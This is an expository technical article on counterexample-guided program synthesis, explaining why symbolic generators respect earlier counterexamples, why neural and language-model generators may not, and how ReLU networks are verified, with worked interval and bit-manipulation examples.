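# Guaranteeing that a neural candidate generator respects earlier counterexamples

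## The loop of candidates and counterexamples

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do on every input. Checking a program against a specification is usually much easier than finding one that satisfies it, so many methods separate the two tasks. A *candidate generator*, also called a learner or synthesiser, proposes a program. A *verifier* then either accepts it or returns a *counterexample*, a concrete input on which the program violates the specification. The counterexample joins a growing store, and the generator proposes again until the verifier accepts a program or somebody ends the run. This loop is known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a way to complete partly written programs.

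The proposal, or *candidate*, may be a program, a logical condition, a policy that controls a machine, or a *certificate*, meaning a mathematical function whose properties prove something about a system. A barrier certificate, for instance, assigns a number to every state of a moving system. If the number is negative in every possible starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never rises as the system moves, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. The *candidate class* is the set of all candidates the generator may propose.

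For most of the loop's history, the generator was a symbolic search, which programmers know how to build so that no later candidate repeats a mistake the verifier has already exposed. Neural networks now often propose the candidates because they can produce plausible ones quickly, but they normally lack this guarantee. Whether anyone can restore it, and how useful it would be, depends on exactly what is guaranteed.

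The verifier is often a SAT or SMT solver. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas about integers, real numbers or machine words. Let $\varphi(c,x)$ mean "candidate $c$ behaves correctly on input $x$". To check $c$, the solver searches for an input that makes $\varphi(c,x)$ false. If it finds one (the answer "sat"), that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists ("unsat"), the candidate is correct.

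A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by adjustable weights $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$, so that its output is $f(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. In a ReLU network $f(z)$ is the larger of 0 and $z$. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. Networks that write text or code produce it in *tokens*, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary can be tiny: Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020), in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, trained a network to write logical conditions with 50 tokens. At each position the last layer gives every token a score $z_i$, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

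$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, including the ones that would make the candidate wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the candidates are the 136 intervals of whole numbers within 0 to 15, inclusive. Only the interval containing exactly the numbers 3 to 9 meets the specification. The generator has no access to the specification and receives only the stored counterexamples, each labeled with the correct answer ("inside" or "outside").

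| Round | Candidate | Verifier's response | Intervals that still fit the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 2 belongs outside | 94 |
| 2 | 3–15 | 12 belongs outside | 54 |
| 3 | 3–11 | 10 belongs outside | 38 |
| 4 | 3–9 | accepted | 38 |

A single counterexample rules out many candidates besides the one that prompted it. The number 2 eliminates the 42 of 136 intervals that contain it (three possible left ends times fourteen possible right ends). The number 12 then eliminates 40 more, and 10 eliminates another 16.

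Of the 38 intervals left at the end, 37 are wrong, some of them badly. The interval 0–1 shares no member with the target, yet it fits the store because every counterexample so far is a number that belongs outside. If the generator had proposed 0–1 in the fourth round, the verifier could have refuted it with 0 or 1, which belong outside, or with any number from 3 to 9, which the candidate wrongly leaves out. The generator proposed 3–9 because of a preference among the intervals that fit the store. Always proposing the largest one produces exactly this run of candidates.

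Suppose the generator ignores its store and proposes 1–12 in the second round. This new candidate contains 2, just as 0–15 did, so the verifier may return 2 again, which would waste the round. The generator could waste a round in the same way on 40 other intervals.

### Four properties

Accounts of the loop tend to run together several things that it might guarantee. They come apart easily, and they depend on different components.

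*Soundness of the result* means that any candidate the loop finally returns meets the specification. It doesn't depend on the generator, because a verifier that accepts only what it has proved will reject wrong candidates however they were generated. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) relies on this when it uses a language model to write certificates for physical systems. It splits the specification into separate conditions and accepts a certificate only when each condition has either an "unsat" verdict from an SMT solver or a proof checked by Lean, a proof assistant with a small trusted core. Before that stage, it tests the conditions on sampled states and rejects any certificate that fails. Passing these tests doesn't prove a certificate correct, since the samples include only finitely many points in a continuous space.

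The protection is only as good as the verifier, though. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, distinguish a verifier that must settle whether a candidate is correct from one that only reports a counterexample if it can find one, and they note that standard CEGIS needs only the weaker kind. The difference matters in practice. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier pipelines, which together verified certificates for 19 of 51 benchmark systems under the pipelines' own conditions, which could leave out a region around the system's resting point or tolerate a small numerical error. When Cao and colleagues rechecked the 19 against the exact conditions, 11 passed. Some of the other eight may still be correct, since the solver's result was inconclusive for four of them, not a refutation.

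*Consistency* is the property at issue when people ask whether a generator respects earlier counterexamples. Let $E_n$ be the set of counterexamples in the store after $n$ rounds. The generator is consistent if its next candidate satisfies

$$\varphi(c_{n+1}, x) \quad \text{for every } x \in E_n .$$

Consistency guarantees that no refuted candidate comes back. Suppose the verifier refuted $c_i$ with the input $x_i$. Then $\varphi(c_i,x_i)$ is false and $x_i$ stays in the store. Every later candidate must be correct on $x_i$, so none of them can be $c_i$. The same argument excludes every other candidate that fails on $x_i$, so consistency is much stronger than a blacklist of past candidates, which could contain 0–15 and still allow 1–12.

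Jha and Seshia include this property in their definition of a learner. They treat a candidate as a set of permitted behaviours, and a learner as a function that maps the examples seen so far to a candidate that includes all the positive examples and excludes all the counterexamples. Their theorems about what the loop can learn therefore assume this property, which a neural generator does not have by default.

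*Termination* means that the loop ends after finitely many rounds. If the candidate class is finite, consistency guarantees termination, because each round permanently removes at least one candidate. For the intervals, this gives a limit of 136 rounds. Counting inputs instead of candidates lowers the limit to 17. A consistent candidate is correct on every input in the store, so each new counterexample must be an input not yet in the store. After 16 refutations, the store would hold all 16 inputs, and the next consistent candidate would be correct on all of them.

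If the candidate class is infinite, the loop may never find a correct candidate even when the class contains one. For example, suppose the class contains intervals of any length, including unbounded ones, and the target is "3 and everything above". A generator that proposes 3–10, then 3–11 after the counterexample 11, then 3–12 after the counterexample 12, and so on, is consistent with the counterexamples at every step but never reaches the target. Jha and Seshia therefore treat termination as guaranteed only for finite classes.

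Termination does not require consistency either. A generator that ignores the store and draws one of the 136 intervals at random each round will find 3–9 with probability one, after 136 attempts on average. Any loop also terminates if its operator sets a budget, as Cao and colleagues do by allowing at most five candidates per problem. When the verifier is sound, consistency helps the loop make progress, because it gives reason to expect that the next round will not repeat the last.

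The remaining property is *the ability to report that a problem is unrealisable*, meaning that no candidate in the class meets the specification. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. The task is to write an expression for the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$, using only addition, $x$, $y$, 0 and 1. The class is infinite, but four inputs are enough to rule out every expression in it. Every such expression equals $ax+by+c$ for some non-negative whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The input $(0,0)$ forces $c=0$, then $(1,0)$ forces $a=1$ and $(0,1)$ forces $b=1$. The expression must therefore equal $x+y$, which gives 2 at $(1,1)$ instead of the correct value, 1.

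The loop can find these inputs by itself. In the run Hu and colleagues describe, the store starts with only $(0,1)$, the generator proposes $x+1$, and the solver refutes it with $(0,0)$. By the fourth round the store holds all four inputs, and a program-analysis tool proves in half a second that no expression fits them.

Hu and colleagues prove that if no candidate fits the stored examples, then none meets the specification. They also prove that some unrealisable problems cannot be detected this way, because every finite store has some candidate that fits it. For example, let the candidates be the constant functions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let the specification require that $f(x)$ exceed $x$ for every whole number $x$. A large enough constant fits any finite store, but no constant meets the specification, so a generator that always respected the stored examples would go on proposing larger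 constants for ever. No algorithm can decide unrealisability in general. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) proves that this is true even for programs without loops, and that the question becomes decidable once all values come from a finite domain. Hu and colleagues' tool proved unrealisability for 59 of 132 test problems, on all of which the existing solvers ran out of time.

To report that no good candidate exists, a generator must prove it, and avoiding bad candidates is not enough. A symbolic search can sometimes provide that proof, but a neural generator's failure to find a candidate doesn't prove that none exists. The system built by Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems. When it runs out of budget, it reports "search exhaustion" rather than claiming that there is no certificate. For the other 24 problems, we can't tell from the failure whether the language model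 missed a certificate or there was none to find.

### Two kinds of neural generator

A neural network can enter the loop in two quite different roles, and consistency means something different in each.

In one role the network is itself the candidate. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, train a network $B$ to serve as a barrier certificate, of a relaxed kind that may rise for a few steps before it must come down. They sample states of the system, train the network on them, and pass the result to an SMT solver. If the solver finds states that break the conditions, they add those states to the training data and train again. The loss has one term for each condition. For the condition that $B$ be negative on starting states, the term is

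$$\frac{1}{|S_I|}\sum_{s \in S_I} \max\bigl(0,\; B(s)+\eta\bigr),$$

where $S_I$ is the set of sampled starting states and $\eta$ is a small safety margin. A state contributes nothing once $B(s)$ is at or below $-\eta$. If all the terms reach exactly zero, the network satisfies the conditions on every stored point, and so it is consistent.

Training stops when the loss is small enough, and Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that it may never reach zero. Because the loss is an average, a single counterexample among 10,000 starting states that breaks the condition by 0.01 adds only about one millionth to it (ignoring the margin). The margin helps, since a state can contribute to the loss and still meet the real condition, but a small remaining loss does not exclude a violation. Papers on the method describe the effect of counterexamples with suitable caution. In *Set-Based Training of Neural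 Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) they "guide" the next round of training, and Wooding and colleagues write of "encouraging" the learner to produce a new candidate. The loop runs until the verifier finds no more counterexamples or someone stops it by hand. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, concedes that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works on a surprising range of problems.

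Write $N_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$. To be consistent with earlier counterexamples, the generator must find, in each round, one set of weights such that $\varphi(N_\theta,x)$ holds for every $x$ in the store. Each counterexample adds a constraint on those weights. For conditions on a single state, or on a state and its successors, anyone can check the result afterwards by evaluating the network on finitely many points.

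In the other role the network takes the stored counterexamples as its input and writes a candidate as its output. Its weights usually stay fixed while the loop runs. Call the candidate that it writes $G_\theta(E)$. A guarantee of consistency is now the claim that

$$\varphi\bigl(G_\theta(E),x\bigr) \quad \text{for every store } E \text{ that some candidate fits, and every } x \in E .$$

The guarantee is hard to establish because it must hold for every store. Even in the interval problem, each of the 16 numbers may be in the store as "inside", in the store as "outside", or absent, which makes about 43 million combinations. Of these, 2,555,903 fit at least one interval, and a network that works for any target must respond to each of them with an interval that fits. A computer could still try them all. It could not do so for the network that Polgreen and colleagues trained, because an example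 there can hold three 32-bit numbers and a true-or-false answer, so a single example has $2^{97}$ possible forms. Their training set of some 29 million programs, with ten examples for each, covers a tiny fraction of the possible stores.

Polgreen and colleagues did not try to make the network respect earlier counterexamples. Their system discards the oldest counterexamples when the store grows too large, and when none of the network's proposals fits every stored example, it sends the verifier the one that fits the most. The result is still sound because an SMT solver checks each candidate before the loop returns it. They acknowledge that termination is not guaranteed. The counterexamples still helped, as the system solved 21 benchmark problems with them, compared with 12 when it used a single fixed set of examples.

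Language models usually play this second role, with the stored examples written into the prompt. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* that including examples in the prompt does not ensure that the model's candidates fit them.

Researchers disagree about where the missing guarantee should come from. Some would have a symbolic search propose the candidates, with the network guiding it at most. Others would train or repair the network until it provably respects the counterexamples, or add an output layer that makes violations impossible by construction. If a model generates candidates token by token, the decoder can mask any token that would lead to a forbidden one. Still others would leave the network unchanged and test each candidate on the stored counterexamples before doing anything else with it. This requires checking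 only the current set of counterexamples, instead of proving that the network respects every possible set. Much of the disagreement is about how often current models contradict counterexamples included in their input, and how large a network can grow before proofs about it become infeasible.

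## Why symbolic generators respect every earlier counterexample

The oldest way to make the generator consistent is to have a symbolic search propose candidates, with the counterexamples as constraints. CEGIS began this way in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006). The programmer writes a *sketch*, an unfinished program that contains the easy parts and leaves holes, marked `??`, for the computer to fill with constants. The programmer also supplies a slow but obviously correct version of the program as the specification.

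One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word. For 1010 0111 the answer is 0000 1000, a word with a single 1 in the right place. A programmer who remembers that there is a fast trick for this, but not how it goes, can write

`~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`

where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides. The system fills the holes with 0 and 1.

### One formula for the whole store

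Let $c$ stand for the values in the holes, $P(x)$ for the output of the specification on input $x$, and $S(x,c)$ for the output of the completed sketch. The task is to find a $c$ such that $P(x)=S(x,c)$ for every $x$. An ordinary SAT solver can't take that question as it stands, because it has no way to express "for every $x$". Solar-Lezama and colleagues therefore use two solvers. One searches for values of the holes that satisfy

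$$\bigwedge_{x\in E_n} P(x)=S(x,c),$$

where $\bigwedge$ joins the requirements with "and", so that there is one for each input in the store $E_n$. The other solver takes the resulting $c$ and searches for an input on which the specification and the sketch disagree. If it finds one, that input joins the store and adds one more requirement to the formula.

Any candidate the first solver returns satisfies the whole conjunction, so it is correct on every stored counterexample. Because the store is part of the formula, a solver that is correct on all formulas is correct on all stores. A neural generator, by contrast, has to be shown consistent over all the stores it might receive.

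With four-bit words, each hole has 16 possible values, so there are 256 candidates. The table shows one possible run, starting from the input 0000.

| Input added to the store | Correct output | Pairs that fit the whole store | Pair the solver returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0001 | 27 | 2 and 3 |
| 1111 | 0000 | 14 | 2 and 1 |
| 0001 | 0010 | 5 | 4 and 1 |
| 0011 | 0100 | 2 | 8 and 1 |
| 0111 | 1000 | 1 | 0 and 1 |

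The second solver refutes each of the first four pairs with the input in the next row, and it accepts the last pair.

Suppose the programmer had written the simpler sketch `x + ??`. The input 0000 forces the constant to be 1. On the input 0010, the correct output is 0001, which forces the constant to be 15 (four-bit addition wraps around at 16). No constant equals both 1 and 15, so the solver returns "unsat" after two inputs, which proves that no completion of the sketch is correct. Solar-Lezama and colleagues call such a sketch buggy.

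An "unsat" verdict applies only to the candidate class given to the solver, which may be smaller than the one the programmer had in mind. To keep the formulas manageable, the system first restricts each hole to a small range of values. If the solver finds nothing there, the system translates the sketch again with a larger range, so an early "unsat" may only mean that the first range was too small.

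### Why the loop ends

The number of candidates and the number of inputs, which limited the interval loop, also limit any loop with a consistent generator and a *complete* verifier, meaning one that returns a counterexample whenever one exists. Each refutation removes at least one candidate from those that fit the store and adds a new input to the store. If the candidate class $\mathcal{C}$ or the set $X$ of possible inputs is finite, there are therefore at most as many counterexamples as the smaller of $|\mathcal{C}|$ and $|X|$. After the last one, the generator either proposes a correct candidate or reports that none fits. When only $X$ is finite, this also requires a generator that can decide whether any candidate in the infinite class fits a given store.

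For intervals within 0 to 15, the bound is 16 counterexamples, and an unlucky run can reach it. Suppose the target is 0–15. The generator first proposes 1–1, and the verifier returns 0, which belongs inside. The generator then proposes 0–0 and receives 1, proposes 0–1 and receives 2, and so on until it proposes 0–14 and receives 15. Each candidate fits all the counterexamples stored at the time.

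Real runs tend to stop far earlier. The hardest test that Solar-Lezama and colleagues report is one round of the AES cipher, where the solver had to find 32,768 unknown bits in lookup tables. The input consists of a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, so the general bound is $2^{256}$ counterexamples, but the loop took 655 iterations. Across their smaller benchmarks, the number of iterations grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown bits and depended little on the number of possible inputs. We would expect roughly this if a typical counterexample removed a fixed fraction of the remaining candidates, since $k$ unknown bits allow $2^k$ candidates and halving them $k$ times leaves one.

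A learner built for a particular class can have a better bound than the general one. *Learning Frameworks for Program Synthesis* (Saha, 2019) describes Sorcar, an algorithm that looks for an *invariant*, a condition that stays true throughout a program's run, by joining conditions from a fixed list with "and". A list of 20 conditions allows about a million combinations, but if a suitable one exists, Sorcar needs at most 40 rounds, twice the number of conditions.

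The counting argument fails if the verifier is incomplete. For some program properties, no algorithm can always decide whether a candidate is correct, so the verifier may neither prove a candidate correct nor find an input that refutes it. No counterexample is then added to the store, and the generator may propose the same candidate again. Saha has the verifier return a formula that describes why the proof failed and is general enough to exclude other candidates that would fail for the same reason. The learner treats this formula as it would a counterexample. In Saha's framework, the loop is guaranteed to find an invariant that the verifier can prove, if one exists.

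With infinitely many candidates and inputs, a generator can be consistent with every counterexample and still never finish, like the one that kept proposing 3–10, 3–11 and 3–12. Searching in a sensible order can ensure that it finishes. Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, find that the synthesis engines of their time all converged either because the candidate space was finite or because they used what the paper calls an Occam learner, which proposes simpler candidates first. Suppose each candidate has a size, only finitely many candidates share any given size, and the learner always proposes a smallest one that fits. If some correct candidate has size 12, the learner can make only finitely many wrong proposals before reaching a correct one. An interval learner that counts "3 and everything above" as a short description would therefore find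 it after discarding finitely many bounded intervals. Löding and colleagues also propose another method, based on orderings of the candidates that contain no infinite descending chain.

The Occam argument holds only if a correct candidate exists. Otherwise, the learner may run forever, like the generator that kept proposing larger constants.

### Memory and the choice of counterexample

The proofs so far let the learner keep everything. Jha and Seshia ask what happens when it can't, and whether it matters which counterexample the verifier picks. They describe the loop as a dialogue between a learner $\mathbf{L}$ and an oracle $\mathbf{O}$:

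$$\mathbf{L}:\mathbf{D}^*\to\mathbf{Q}\times\mathcal{C}, \qquad \mathbf{O}:\mathbf{D}^*\times\mathbf{Q}\to\mathbf{R}.$$

Here $\mathbf{D}^*$ is the set of possible histories of questions and answers, $\mathbf{Q}$ is the set of questions and $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of answers. The learner uses the history so far to produce its next question and current candidate, and the oracle uses the history and the question to produce an answer. In CEGIS, the learner may ask for an example of correct behaviour or for a counterexample to its candidate. For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia use a weak notion of success called learning in the limit. The learner's candidate must be correct and stay the same from some round on, but the learner need not be able to detect when this has happened.

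A learner that discards counterexamples can keep proposing the same wrong candidates. Suppose the target is again 3–9, and the learner keeps only the latest counterexample and proposes the largest interval that fits it. The candidate 0–15 fails on 2, so the learner proposes 3–15, which fails on 12. The learner no longer has the 2, so it proposes 0–11, the largest interval without 12. The verifier can then return 2 again, which leads back to 3–15, and the two candidates can alternate forever. The verifier still rejects every wrong candidate, but the loop makes no progress. The system built by Polgreen and colleagues runs the same risk when it discards its oldest counterexamples.

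This learner can keep repeating candidates even if the verifier chooses counterexamples more carefully. If the verifier always returns the smallest one, for example, the learner cycles through 1–15, 2–15, 3–15 and 0–9. Remembering a summary of what it has seen helps. Once the learner knows one number inside the target, it needs to store only four numbers: the smallest and largest known to be inside, and the nearest known to be outside on each side. Any interval that fits those four fits everything the learner has seen.

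Jha and Seshia's finite-memory learner is of this better kind. It keeps its previous candidate, the latest answers and limited other information, and its next candidate must still fit all the earlier examples. They prove that, for such learners, a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample is no more powerful than one that returns an arbitrary counterexample. The proof simulates the first verifier using the second. Given an arbitrary counterexample $k$, the learner submits the one-element candidates $\{0\}$, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and so on, and the first that the verifier rejects is the smallest number outside the target. If the learner tests only numbers in its original candidate, it finds the smallest counterexample to that candidate in at most $k$ extra questions.

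A verifier that looks only for small counterexamples does weaken the loop. Engineers often use such verifiers, for instance when they check a design for errors that show up within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the target is either the set of all whole numbers or a stretch from 0 up to some last number, and the learner receives members of the target one after another. With an unrestricted verifier the learner first proposes all whole numbers. If a counterexample comes back, the target must stop somewhere, and from then on the learner can propose the stretch up to the largest member seen so far, which will eventually be right. Now suppose the verifier reports only counterexamples below 100. If the target is 0–150, it has nothing to report about any candidate, and the learner can never rule out that the target goes on for ever. (Jha and Seshia prove the loss with other families of sets, but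 in those the smallest or largest member seen so far would already lead a learner to the target, so this family makes the point more safely.)

For the same family, a verifier restricted to counterexamples smaller than some correct example it has already shown can't return any, because every number outside the target is larger than every number inside it. This restriction can only harm a learner with unlimited memory. Jha and Seshia conclude that it sometimes helps a learner with finite memory, because the learner can choose candidates to find out what the largest example so far was, then use this to recover examples it had to discard.

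For finite classes, the main question is how quickly the loop finds a solution. Jha and Seshia prove that solving a synthesis problem with the fewest possible questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on all instances. Each input rules out some wrong candidates, and finding the fewest inputs that together rule out all of them is a *set cover* problem, a standard hard problem of covering a collection with as few sets as possible. A loop that doesn't need to minimize the number of questions avoids this difficulty, though each call to the solver may still be hard.

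They also give a lower bound, the *teaching dimension* of the class, which is the number of labeled examples that a helpful teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out a target. For the intervals it is four. To single out 3–9, the teacher must say that 3 and 9 are inside and that 2 and 10 are outside, because leaving out any of these would allow a neighbouring interval that differs only at that number. The bound applies to a learner that must identify the target from examples alone. The loop can end sooner if the verifier accepts a lucky guess, as in the opening section, where the run ended after three counterexamples with 38 intervals still possible. In some classes the teaching dimension is very large. If the candidates are the empty set and the 16 sets with one number each, a teacher can single out the empty set only by ruling out all 16 numbers.

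### What the guarantee costs

Respecting every earlier counterexample can take a lot of solver time. In the 2006 experiments, on a 1.3 GHz processor, the system took about a second to complete a sketch that counts the ones in an 8-bit word. For 16-bit words it took 17 minutes, almost all of it in the solver that proposes candidates. Computers and solvers have improved greatly since then, but growth this steep can quickly cancel out those gains. Hints from the programmer sometimes help more than a faster machine. In another series of runs on the 16-bit problem, the total time fell from 1,594 seconds to 22 when the programmer specified that the first shift in the program was by one place and that each later shift was a multiple of the one before.

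Verifying candidates can take longer than generating them. On the AES sketch, the proposing solver took 13 minutes and the verifying solver took 66, so a faster generator would have saved little time unless it also reduced the number of rounds.

A limit that is harder to remove is that somebody has to supply the class of candidates. Sketching needs an outline of the program and a maximum width for the constants, and it handles only finite programs, which take input of a fixed size and always stop. When Solar-Lezama and colleagues synthesized a fast multiplication algorithm, the proof covered only 12-bit numbers. The algorithm is correct for numbers of any length, but the programmer has to establish that separately. Tools that search for invariants need a supply of basic conditions to combine. In *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues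 (2021) describe a small problem with two unknown conditions, whose solutions are $r=m+2n$ and $r=m-2n$. HoIce, which they count among the state-of-the-art solvers for such problems, never finishes on this one because it is poor at finding conditions that involve more than two variables. Its candidates would all be wrong, even though they would respect every earlier counterexample.

The guarantee also depends on the solver and on the translation of programs into formulas, either of which may contain bugs. If the solver returns a candidate, anyone can check it by running it on the stored inputs. An "unsat" answer requires more trust because there is no candidate to run. Many SAT solvers can output a proof of unsatisfiability for a small independent program to check, but the proof covers only the formula. If the translation left out some candidates, one of them could still fit the stored inputs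 even though the proof is valid.

### Networks that guide a symbolic search

Most of these limits concern finding a good candidate in a large class, and neural networks are good at guessing where to look. A generator can use those guesses and still respect every earlier counterexample, as long as a symbolic procedure makes the final decision on each candidate.

In the simplest arrangement, the network sets the order of the search. DeepCoder, which Matej Balog and colleagues presented in 2017, is the standard example. Its network takes the input-output examples and estimates which operations the program is likely to contain, and an ordinary search then tries programs with those operations first. The search rejects any program that fails an example, however likely the network rated it. A language model can also set the search order if the search gives priority to operations that appear in the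 model's attempts, including the failed ones.

Using a network to order candidates leaves the other guarantees intact as long as the network never removes a candidate. In a finite class, a misleading network slows the search, but the search still eventually reaches every candidate and can report that none fits. The softmax function prevents the network from excluding a wrong token, but this is harmless here and even useful, because a correct candidate also keeps some probability. If an engineer saves time by dropping everything below a probability threshold, an exhausted search no longer proves that the problem is unrealisable, because the only solution may have been dropped.

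A network can also choose which examples to give the solver. In *Learning to Select Examples for Program Synthesis*, Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2017) work on programs that draw 32-by-32-pixel diagrams. Each pixel of the target picture is an example, so there are 1,024 constraints, and building a formula from all of them takes a lot of computation. CEGIS adds pixels one at a time but must call the solver after each. Pu and colleagues note that its running time is erratic, because a formula with a moderate number of constraints can be harder to solve than one with few or many. They compare this to a Sudoku, where the first and last numbers are easy to fill in and the middle ones are hard.

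Their network looks at the pixels chosen so far and estimates the probability of each remaining pixel's true colour. The system then adds the pixel with the lowest probability, the one that the network finds most surprising. The reasoning behind this is short. Let $N(D)$ be the number of candidates that fit a set of examples $D$. If all candidates are equally likely, the probability of a further example $e$ is

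$$\Pr(e\mid D)=\frac{N(D\cup\{e\})}{N(D)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every $e$, so the least probable example is also the one that leaves the fewest candidates.

The interval problem shows how well this can work if the probabilities are exact. For the target 3–9, the least probable single fact is that 3 belongs inside, which is true of 52 of the 136 intervals. Adding that 2 belongs outside leaves 13 intervals, adding that 9 belongs inside leaves 7, and adding that 10 belongs outside leaves only the target. A perfect teacher would choose the same four examples. By comparison, the first counterexample in the opening section left 94 intervals.

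A trained network only approximates these probabilities, so its selection may omit a necessary pixel. Pu and colleagues therefore use the selected pixels as the initial store for ordinary CEGIS, which adds any that are missing. Every program the system returns reproduces the whole picture, however poor the network is. On 500 random pictures, drawn from a class of about $10^{23}$ programs, this combination was the fastest on average of the six methods compared, followed by plain CEGIS. The method assumes that the correct output for every input is available in advance, which is true of a picture. If the examples have to come from a verifier, there is no list for the network to choose from.

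Kobayashi and colleagues' tool looks for a logical condition on whole numbers that holds for a set of positive examples and fails for a set of negative ones. It trains a small neural network to tell the two sets apart, then reads likely inequalities from the weights. In one case, a unit had the weights 4.04 and 6.06 and the constant 18.18, which are close to the ratio 2 : 3 : 9. This correctly suggested that the sign of $2x_1+3x_2+9$ mattered. The tool collects several such inequalities, discards the network, and uses a classical method to search for an and/or combination of them that fits all the examples.

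The classical step also means that the tool fails by producing no formula instead of a wrong one. This happens when a positive and a negative example satisfy exactly the same inequalities, because no combination of those inequalities can separate them. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the tool on 20 random conditions of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", each with 2,601 examples, and ran every configuration three times on each condition. The best configurations always found a formula that fitted all the examples, while the weakest, with a single layer of eight hidden units, did so in 37% of runs. A poor network therefore makes the tool find a formula less often, but any formula it finds still fits all the examples.

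The roles of the network and the classical method are harder to separate when the examples have the form "if this point satisfies the condition, so does that one", which is common in the search for invariants. The classical method needs labels, but the correct label of a point may then be unknown. Kobayashi and colleagues train the network until its answers satisfy all the stored implications, then use those answers as labels. A formula that matches these labels is still consistent with the stored examples. But training may never satisfy all the implications, and if no formula matches the network's labels, one might still match a different choice of labels.

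## Why the same property is hard to prove of a small network

Checking one candidate against its store takes little computation. For example, three comparisons show that the interval 3–9 leaves out 2, 12 and 10. It is much harder to prove that a network will produce a consistent candidate for every store. A symbolic search includes the store in the formula it solves, but a network with fixed weights takes the store only as input, so a proof has to account for all the arithmetic the network performs on it.

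### How a network can lose a counterexample

Polgreen and colleagues describe a simple network that makes this easy to follow. An encoder turns each example, consisting of inputs and the correct output, into a list of numbers called an encoding. The network merges the encodings by keeping the largest value at each position in the lists. A decoder turns the merged list into 5,000 scores, 50 for each of the program's 100 positions, and the highest score at each program position determines the token there.

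Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that an encoding has only two positions and that the store holds two examples, with encodings $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.8)$. The merged list is $(0.9, 0.8)$. The decoder writes a program from it, and the verifier refutes the program with a counterexample whose encoding is $(0.5, 0.6)$. The new merged list is

$$\bigl(\max(0.9,\,0.1,\,0.5),\ \max(0.2,\,0.8,\,0.6)\bigr) = (0.9,\,0.8).$$

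The decoder receives the same input as before, so it again writes the program that the verifier has just refuted. If the verifier then returns the same counterexample, the loop repeats without making progress.

Longer encodings make such accidents rarer but don't rule them out. With $d$ positions, some set of at most $d$ examples supplies all the maxima, and deleting every other example from the store would leave the output unchanged. Losing those other examples is harmless only if the remaining ones imply them. In the interval problem, for instance, four well-chosen numbers sum up any store that contains a number inside the target, and a network could in principle keep just those. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the examples a network keeps imply the rest. Polgreen and colleagues train their network to reproduce a known program token by token. The loss function never runs the network's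 program, so a program with one wrong token counts as nearly right even if it fails on every stored example.

The experiments used a different, larger network because the simple one solved only the most trivial problems. The larger network reads the values of each example in sequence, runs a separate decoder for each example, and merges the decoders' outputs instead of the encodings. It works better in practice, but it also has no component that marks a refuted program as forbidden.

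For the intervals within 0 to 15, one could build a network by hand that respects every store. It would have two inputs for each number, 32 in total. One input is 1 if the number is known to be inside the interval, and the other is 1 if it is known to be outside. The network would also have one hidden unit for each of the 2,555,903 stores that fit some interval. Each unit outputs $\max(0, 1-k)$, where $k$ is the number of inputs that differ from the unit's own store. Exactly one unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0, so the last layer only needs to map each unit to an interval that fits its store. This network is a lookup table, and the proof is easy because the builder knows what every unit is for. Training doesn't provide that information, so a proof about a trained network has to start from the weights.

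### Following every input through a ReLU network

A network verifier searches for an input for which the claim is false, as an SMT solver does when checking a program. If a complete search finds none, the claim is true.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU units. A unit is *active* when its weighted sum is positive and it outputs that sum unchanged, and *inactive* when the sum is negative and it outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method, can quickly find a violating input or show that there is none. But $n$ units can have $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. Their networks had 300 units, which allows about $10^{90}$ combinations.

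Most of the cases never need checking, because a tool can often determine in advance that a unit stays active or inactive throughout the region of interest. The simplest way is to calculate intervals through the network, layer by layer. If a unit's inputs lie in known ranges, so does its weighted sum. If that sum lies between 0.2 and 3, for example, the unit is always active and needs no case split.

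Intervals are fast to compute but can be very loose. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and let the output be their difference:

$$\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(x).$$

The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic subtracts these ranges without using the fact that both units receive the same $x$.

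Better bounds keep some of that connection by enclosing each unit between two straight lines in $x$. On this range,

$$\frac{x}{2}\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(x)\;\le\;\frac{x+1}{2}.$$

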